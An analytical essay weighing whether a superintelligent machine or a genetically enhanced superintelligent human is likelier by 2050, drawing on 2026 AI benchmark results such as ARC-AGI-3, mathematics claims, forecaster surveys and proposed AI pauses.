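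The most famous claim came a month earlier, in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. An answer carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI said the model took 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the accusation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what a machine can do without human help.

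If the famous results mostly hold up, a machine regularly solves problems that specialists could not, which was one of the signs of being far better than the best human in a field. No living mathematician has made major advances in so many areas at once. But research also involves choosing good questions and explaining the answers, and the machine's record on these is much worse. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them.

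So I think the evidence better supports a claim about proving theorems than one about mathematics as a whole. Even the claim about theorems depends on proofs that experts are still checking.

### Puzzles that ordinary people can solve

For several years, the best evidence against general machine intelligence came from puzzles that untrained people found easy. François Chollet, who argued that exceptional brains achieve little by themselves, created the best-known set, ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers checked that people could solve the puzzles. Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the hidden tasks of the first version, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in the second.

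Machines eventually mastered both versions. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. People have solved every game, but The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch.

| Model | Score recorded by ARC Prize |
|---|---|
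| All leading models, March 2026 | Below 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 percent remarkably high because it was about 20 times the score of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. He also found it terribly low, since people reliably score above 90 percent and the same model could work on research problems in mathematics. He thought that if the trend continued, machines would master the test by the end of the year, and they did so sooner.

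#### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses.

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, on the same games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness lets it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and uses software to condense the record when it gets too long. The difference in scores therefore comes from memory, not a better model.

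With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it was above 98 percent at both effort levels.

About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent with similar memory settings, instead of 7.8 percent. In response, Chollet objected to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

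The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Ordinary people have lost their lead at ARC-AGI-3 when the Provider Adapter is used. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

#### What ordinary people still do better

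Developers can train models for a test once its format is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The company could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one ordinary game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

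We would expect this if part of the improvement came from practice at one kind of puzzle. Practice doesn't explain the whole rise, since even with it the earlier models could not have scored 99.9 percent on games they hadn't seen. But Ning's result is for Opus 5, and it would be useful to know how Astra does on games that no developer could have anticipated.

Ordinary people also outperform machines at physical work. AI Impacts once placed robots in the slow and clumsy part of the human range. Robots have improved since, but none can yet cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen as dependably as an average adult. This gap matters a great deal to the economy, but cooking isn't an intellectual field, so a computer could be superintelligent without being able to do it.

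In written work, people's remaining advantage is mostly steadiness and judgement. The AI blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197*, in December 2026, that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. He kept using an older model from another company for most of his work. This is only one user's opinion, but it fits the pattern of the mathematics manuscripts, which combined impressive results with poor explanations.

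### From some fields to nearly all

The many successes on record don't show that machines will do as well in every other field, because researchers didn't choose these fields at random. Chess, Go and draughts have exact rules and indisputable results, which make performance easy to measure and the games easy for machines to learn. Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a proof. Nobody keeps a rating list for political judgement or wisdom, so we would know less about a machine's progress there even if it were just as fast. It may well be slower, because a developer can't reward good judgement automatically without a way to recognise it.

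AI Impacts makes the same point about its own histories, most of which are about board games. A commenter on Grace's essay suggests another source of bias, which is that people may choose competitive games because practice makes a large difference. In that case, much of the 2,000-point range in chess comes from training, and the time machines took to cross it is weak evidence of how long they would take to cross the range of general intelligence.

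#### When a high score means little

A benchmark can also measure something other than its name suggests. In November 2026, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced that its program had scored 79.9 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks meant to test abilities a superintelligence would need. The best model in the benchmark's paper had scored 51.6 when given the least guidance. Unizen's program ran on a laptop for about 20 cents and used no language model. It solved each task with formulas built and tuned for that task.

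The score is unofficial and comes from an advertisement. Even if it is right, the program still couldn't handle a sixty-first task, just as the student's script that beat the average person on some IQ tests could do almost nothing else. A high score is evidence of general ability only if the makers didn't build the system around the test.

Hidden test sets help with this, and ARC Prize uses them for its main results. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows why they matter. By late July 2026, outside researchers had reported scores of 100 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, while the best recorded score on the hidden games was 30.2 percent. The researchers' systems used elaborate custom harnesses, and anyone can study the public games in advance.

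#### Reliability

Most benchmarks count how many separate questions a system gets right, while real projects are long chains of steps. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the project, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

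In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can find a bad step, so an unreliable system can keep trying until its proof passes. No such checker exists for a company's strategy or a peace treaty. In that kind of work, a machine that answers brilliantly nine times out of ten may be less useful than a sensible person, because somebody has to work out which answers are wrong.

#### How long the last fields could take

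Suppose a superintelligence must lead in 17 of the 20 intellectual fields on Sotos's wheel, and machines pass the best human in each field at a random time within a century, independently of the other fields. On average, machines would take 100 × k/21 years to lead in k fields. They would lead in one field after about 5 years, in 10 after 48 and in 17 after 81. Superintelligence would therefore arrive, on average, more than 30 years after machines took the lead in half the fields.

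In the era of game programs, progress in chess did little for Go, which needed a different method. Grace also argued in 2015 that general performance wouldn't jump if it combined many skills, each improving gradually at a different time.

She also gave reasons why a general machine might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points, and a general method might improve as much with size. She says every step of the estimate is doubtful. It also uses differences among existing brains to predict the effect of doubling a brain's size.

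There is now better evidence that machines can improve in several fields at once. The same families of language models have improved at mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzle games within the same year, without a separate invention for each. In the example above, shared progress would bring the seventeenth field much closer to the tenth, but gaps could remain wherever developers have no good way to train a model or to tell whether it has succeeded.

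### Correcting the starting probability

Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI within ten years of 2026, ignoring what machines can already do. To correct for that, we need to estimate how much more likely machines' record so far would be if AGI were less than ten years away than if it were not.

The games alone should change the estimate very little, because people could build excellent chess and Go programs whether or not general intelligence was close. The results of 2026 are stronger evidence. Suppose general models had a 50 percent chance of reaching this level in mathematics and unfamiliar games if AGI were less than ten years away, and a 5 percent chance if it were further off. The results would then be ten times as likely in the first case, which would raise the probability that AGI is less than ten years away from 2.6 percent to 21 percent.

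Mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 both reward the kind of reasoning that developers have been training, and similar models produced both results. The two results are therefore not independent evidence, and multiplying by ten for each would be a mistake.

AGI would still not be a superintelligence, because it only has to match people. In chess and Go, machines went far beyond the best human, but in draughts they could not, because the best possible play is not far above the best human's. Applying Laplace's rule to two successes in three cases gives a chance of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60 percent, that machines will go far beyond people in the next field. We use this as a rough chance that AGI would go on to become a superintelligence before the ten years are over, which gives the last column of this table.

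| How many times likelier the record is if AGI is near | AGI within ten years | Superintelligence within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 21% | 13% |
| 30 | 45% | 27% |

Someone who expects most of the mathematics to fail review might choose 3, and someone who thinks the remaining fields will soon follow might choose 30. The 60 percent is even less certain, because it is based on three board games and assumes that nearly all fields will move together. Anyone who agrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that machines will have lasting weaknesses should therefore use a lower figure.

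## Which is more likely to come first

A superintelligent machine is much more likely than a superintelligent person to exist by 2050. Under the middle assumptions in the comparison below, the machine has about a 29 percent chance and the person has about a 1 in 14,000 chance. The person is less likely mainly because people take so long to grow up. Anyone who will be 20 by the end of 2050 has to be conceived by about March 2030, and no laboratory has a method that could give such a child an IQ of 250.

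A superintelligent computer could be "more likely" than a superintelligent human in three senses: more likely to be possible, more likely to ever exist, or more likely to exist by a given date. These senses differ because a superintelligence might be possible without ever existing, or might exist one day but not by 2050.

A superintelligent human and a superintelligent computer both seem possible. Human DNA probably contains enough variation to produce a person ten standard deviations above average in intelligence, and we know of nothing that would stop machines at the level of the best human. A twenty-year childhood would delay the superintelligent human but has little effect on whether one will ever exist. Someone who thinks parents will eventually use any technique that works could give each a better than even chance of existing someday and still be nearly certain that the computer will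 come first.

### From laboratory to adult

An ordinary birth is a very unlikely route to a superintelligent person. About 3.3 billion people were or will be born between 2007 and 2030, and they will turn 20 between 2027 and 2050. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the chance that any of them is ten SDs above the mean, the stand-in for superintelligence, is about 1 in 40 trillion. If the curve is wrong at that extreme and one in every trillion births produces such a person, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

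Deliberate enhancement has a better chance, but four things have to go right:

1. A laboratory needs a working method, either about thirteen rounds of selection with lab-made eggs and sperm or hundreds of safe edits to one embryo.
2. Somebody has to use it, with a government's permission or illegally.
3. The gain has to be about 150 IQ points.
4. The child has to grow up.

A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2047, but a laboratory would need the whole method almost immediately, because every round of selection comes before conception. If it perfected lab-made human eggs in 2031 and spent a year on selection, the child would turn 20 in about 2052. Raising some children first to check the predictions would add most of another generation.

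Twenty is a somewhat arbitrary age. If a 15-year-old could outdo the best adults, the deadline for conception would move to early 2035. It can't move much later than that, because IQ compares children with others of the same age. A six-year-old could in principle rank ten SDs above the average and still know less physics than a professor. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but nobody has a method for that either.

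### What forecasters expect of machines

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest estimates. Kokotajlo gave his own estimate in an interview covered by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much more cautious estimates from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

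| Forecast | What has to exist | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows AI much |
| Kokotajlo, in Sözcü | AI smarter, faster and cheaper than people in every field | About 50% by 2029 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 50% by 2047 |
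| Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than nine professionals in ten in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 40% by 2050 |

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, so the chance by 2050 is roughly half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. The same calculation gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

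These forecasts are about different machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It could meet that standard and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematicians. The machine that Lifland and colleagues describe is closer to superintelligence, but it only has to be better than top experts, not far better.

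#### Is the panel too slow?

The panel has already underestimated AI at least once. In spring 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3.1 hours for one model.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier forecast by the same panel, in which the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept the solution, the panel was right that AI would probably reach this milestone but expected it to take much longer. However, both examples concern programming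 and mathematics, where progress is unusually easy to measure, so the panel may be less mistaken about medicine or law.

#### Is the AI Futures Project too fast?

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

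From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up AI.

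Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that AI probably helps less than it seems to. Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them 12 times as productive. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts they believe that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of the team to keep the latest AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a speed-up of about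 1.3 times.

Tadepalli's second figure is probably too low as a measure of all the help AI gives, because OpenAI asked researchers to compare the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. But he also makes the good point that when researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computers for experiments. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI may therefore come from those extra computers.

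The team's changing forecasts are another reason for caution. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 in his April 2025 forecast to December 2030 in his January 2026 forecast. That January, the team's date for superintelligence was 2034, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. By April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates were getting earlier, and by November they had reached 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a forecast that moves by several years within ten months should have a much wider range than any one version suggests.

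Zvi takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent likely, and says some people wrongly treat full superintelligence that year as the default. The disagreement about 2027 matters little for 2050, because even if a 2027 forecast is ten years too early, more than a decade would remain.

### From matching people to far exceeding them

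In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines. They ran the survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 experts replied. Respondents assumed that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and estimated how long it would take for a machine to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

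People who had attended AGI conferences gave a median probability of 90 percent that the step to superintelligence would take no more than thirty years, while some of the most cited AI researchers gave 50 percent. All the groups answered before today's kind of language model existed, so the survey mostly shows that experts used to expect the step to take years or decades.

Many forecasters now expect progress toward a superintelligent computer to be quick, because a machine that can do AI research can help build its successor. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who until this year led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress within a year or two. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

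Tadepalli points out that METR's findings don't support this step, because METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI research will speed up, but think progress in other fields must wait for data from outside the laboratory. For a forecast about 2050, this disagreement matters more than exactly when an automated researcher arrives, because a long wait in many fields could keep a machine below the "nearly all" standard for decades.

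### What could delay the machine

Money will eventually limit the growth of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimated that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on computers for one model today would spend about $100 billion in five years and nearly $10 trillion in ten, about a twelfth of what the world now produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow by the mid-2030s. Shortages of chips and electricity may slow it sooner, since factories and power stations take years to build.

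That would slow progress but not stop it. At Genewein's rates, cheaper computing and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, although finding better algorithms may require increasingly large experiments. If machines are still far from superintelligence in 2036, progress over the following decade will probably be slower than in the previous one.

The methods could also stall. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70 percent chance that AI would make a leading company's human programmers unnecessary by 2030, and a nearly 90 percent chance by 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. He worried, among other things, that AI systems might improve more slowly in judgement and in reliably doing what people want than in narrow technical skill, which could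 delay the replacement of programmers. Eli Lifland worried that there might not be enough good training data. Both raised their estimates after METR's report, but both problems remain.

#### The pauses of 2026

Governments or companies could also deliberately halt work on the machine. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

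The delay is at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Even a delay of a few years would barely change the chance of a superintelligent machine by 2050.

Legislation could matter much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal law under which a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Banning release would not by itself prevent a superintelligence, because the unreleased model would still exist. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A strict limit could allow machines that match the best people but forbid any that far exceed them.

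Governments may well do none of this. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed the call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express. But alarming forecasts make a halt more likely. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause because they expect an automated researcher so soon. If enough people believe their forecast, the resulting pause could keep it from coming true.

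### A comparison for 2050

The percentages in this table are illustrative and were not measured. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have, so multiplying the percentages gives the total. For the person, the total also includes the chance of an ordinary ten-SD birth.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | | | |
| A method works by early 2030 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
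| Somebody uses it in time | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| The gain is large enough | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| The child becomes a capable adult by 2050 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of an ordinary ten-SD birth | 1 in 40 trillion | 1 in 500,000 | 0.3% |
| **Superintelligent person by 2050** | **1 in 4 million** | **1 in 14,000** | **1.7%** |
| **Machine** | | | |
| AI matches professionals by 2050, if nobody halts it | 15% | 60% | 95% |
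| It goes on to far exceed the best people by 2050 | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| No halt prevents this | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| **Superintelligent machine by 2050** | **1.5%** | **29%** | **81%** |

The middle figure of 60 percent for matching professionals lies between the estimates of the expert panel and the AI Futures Project. The halt has its own row because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down much. The panel's 40 percent isn't based on that assumption, so combining it with the halt row could count the halt twice.

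The table's 29 percent is close to what the corrected prior implies. That prior gave a 13 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, which would come to 28 percent over the 24 years to the end of 2050 if the yearly chance stayed the same.

On the middle inputs, a superintelligent computer is about 4,000 times as likely as a superintelligent human. Splitting an event into many steps can make it look too unlikely, because slight excess doubt at each step compounds. But even if the middle estimate for the human is a thousand times too low, the true probability is only 7 percent.

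A reader could reach the opposite conclusion in several ways:

- One is to combine the high column for the person with the low column for the machine, which gives 1.7 percent against 1.5. This reader thinks biologists have a one-in-ten chance of perfecting the method in little more than three years, and that AI has only a 15 percent chance of matching professionals in 24.
- Another is to keep the middle estimate for the machine and be very optimistic about biology. Each of the person's four steps would then need a chance of at least 73 percent.
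- A third is to expect a halt. With the other middle inputs for the machine and the high estimate for the person, the reader has to be more than 95 percent sure that a halt will keep superintelligent machines from existing until after 2050. With the middle estimate for the person, the reader has to be 99.98 percent sure.

A later deadline makes a superintelligent human much more likely. For a 2100 deadline, the child could be conceived as late as 2080. If the four steps then had chances of 50, 50, 30 and 90 percent, the combined chance would be about 7 percent. If the panel's 80 percent for AGI by 2100 replaced the 60 percent in the table, the chance of a superintelligent machine would be 38 percent. The machine would then be about six times as likely as the human, instead of 4,000 times.

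### How each could change the other's chances

The two events aren't independent, although the table treats them as if they were. Stephen Hsu argued in Nautilus in 2015 that asking whether AI or genetic modification will matter more neglects how they interact. Each could speed up the other, because machine learning finds the patterns in DNA that predict intelligence, and more intelligent people would design better machine learning.

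Hsu thought genetic enhancement would probably have begun by 2050. He expected enhanced people to then drive change for the next hundred years, though machines might eventually surpass them. He granted that machines seem easier to improve than a living species, which changes one generation at a time. But he thought progress in genetics would be rapid, and that ethical concerns would limit experiments on machines once they had memories and a sense of free will.

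His timetable made sense when he wrote. He cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which experts expected human-level machines around 2050 and superhuman ones less than thirty years later. Enhanced children conceived in 2050 would be adults by about 2070, in time to work on the last part of the problem. If superintelligent machines arrive in the 2030s, those children will be born far too late to help.

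In Hsu's loop, AI can help geneticists as soon as it is good enough, but an enhanced child can't help AI researchers for about twenty years. If AI solved the genetics by 2032 and a clinic used the results at once, the child would still be a toddler in 2035. She would become the first superintelligence only if AI transformed human genetics and then failed to reach superintelligence for another two decades. AI can therefore make a superintelligent person more likely to exist eventually without making her much more likely to come first.

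#### If AI stopped for decades

A long halt to AI development would give a superintelligent human time to come first. If biologists needed 15 years to perfect a method and the child needed 20 to grow up, the halt would have to last about 35 years. According to Sözcü, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would use worldwide regulation to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 12 in 2040.

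Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, favour halting AI development and making people more intelligent in the meantime. Those people might then work out how to build a safe machine. A few hundred researchers at von Neumann's level might be enough, which would require much smaller gains than reaching an IQ of 250. So the plan could succeed without producing a superintelligent person.

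The halt would be hard to maintain while the children grow up. Chips and algorithms might keep improving for other uses, which would make the halt easier to break each year. The enhanced researchers would also be unusually good at building AI, so a superintelligent machine might follow soon after the halt ended, or even before then if some of them ignored it.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI development is halted for most of the century, and that a superintelligent person has a 10 percent chance of coming first with a halt and a 0.5 percent chance without one. The person's overall chance is then 2.4 percent, and five-sixths of that comes from the halt. These inputs are invented too, but any plausible ones give a similar result. The estimate therefore depends less on human genetics than on whether governments would keep AI stopped for a generation.
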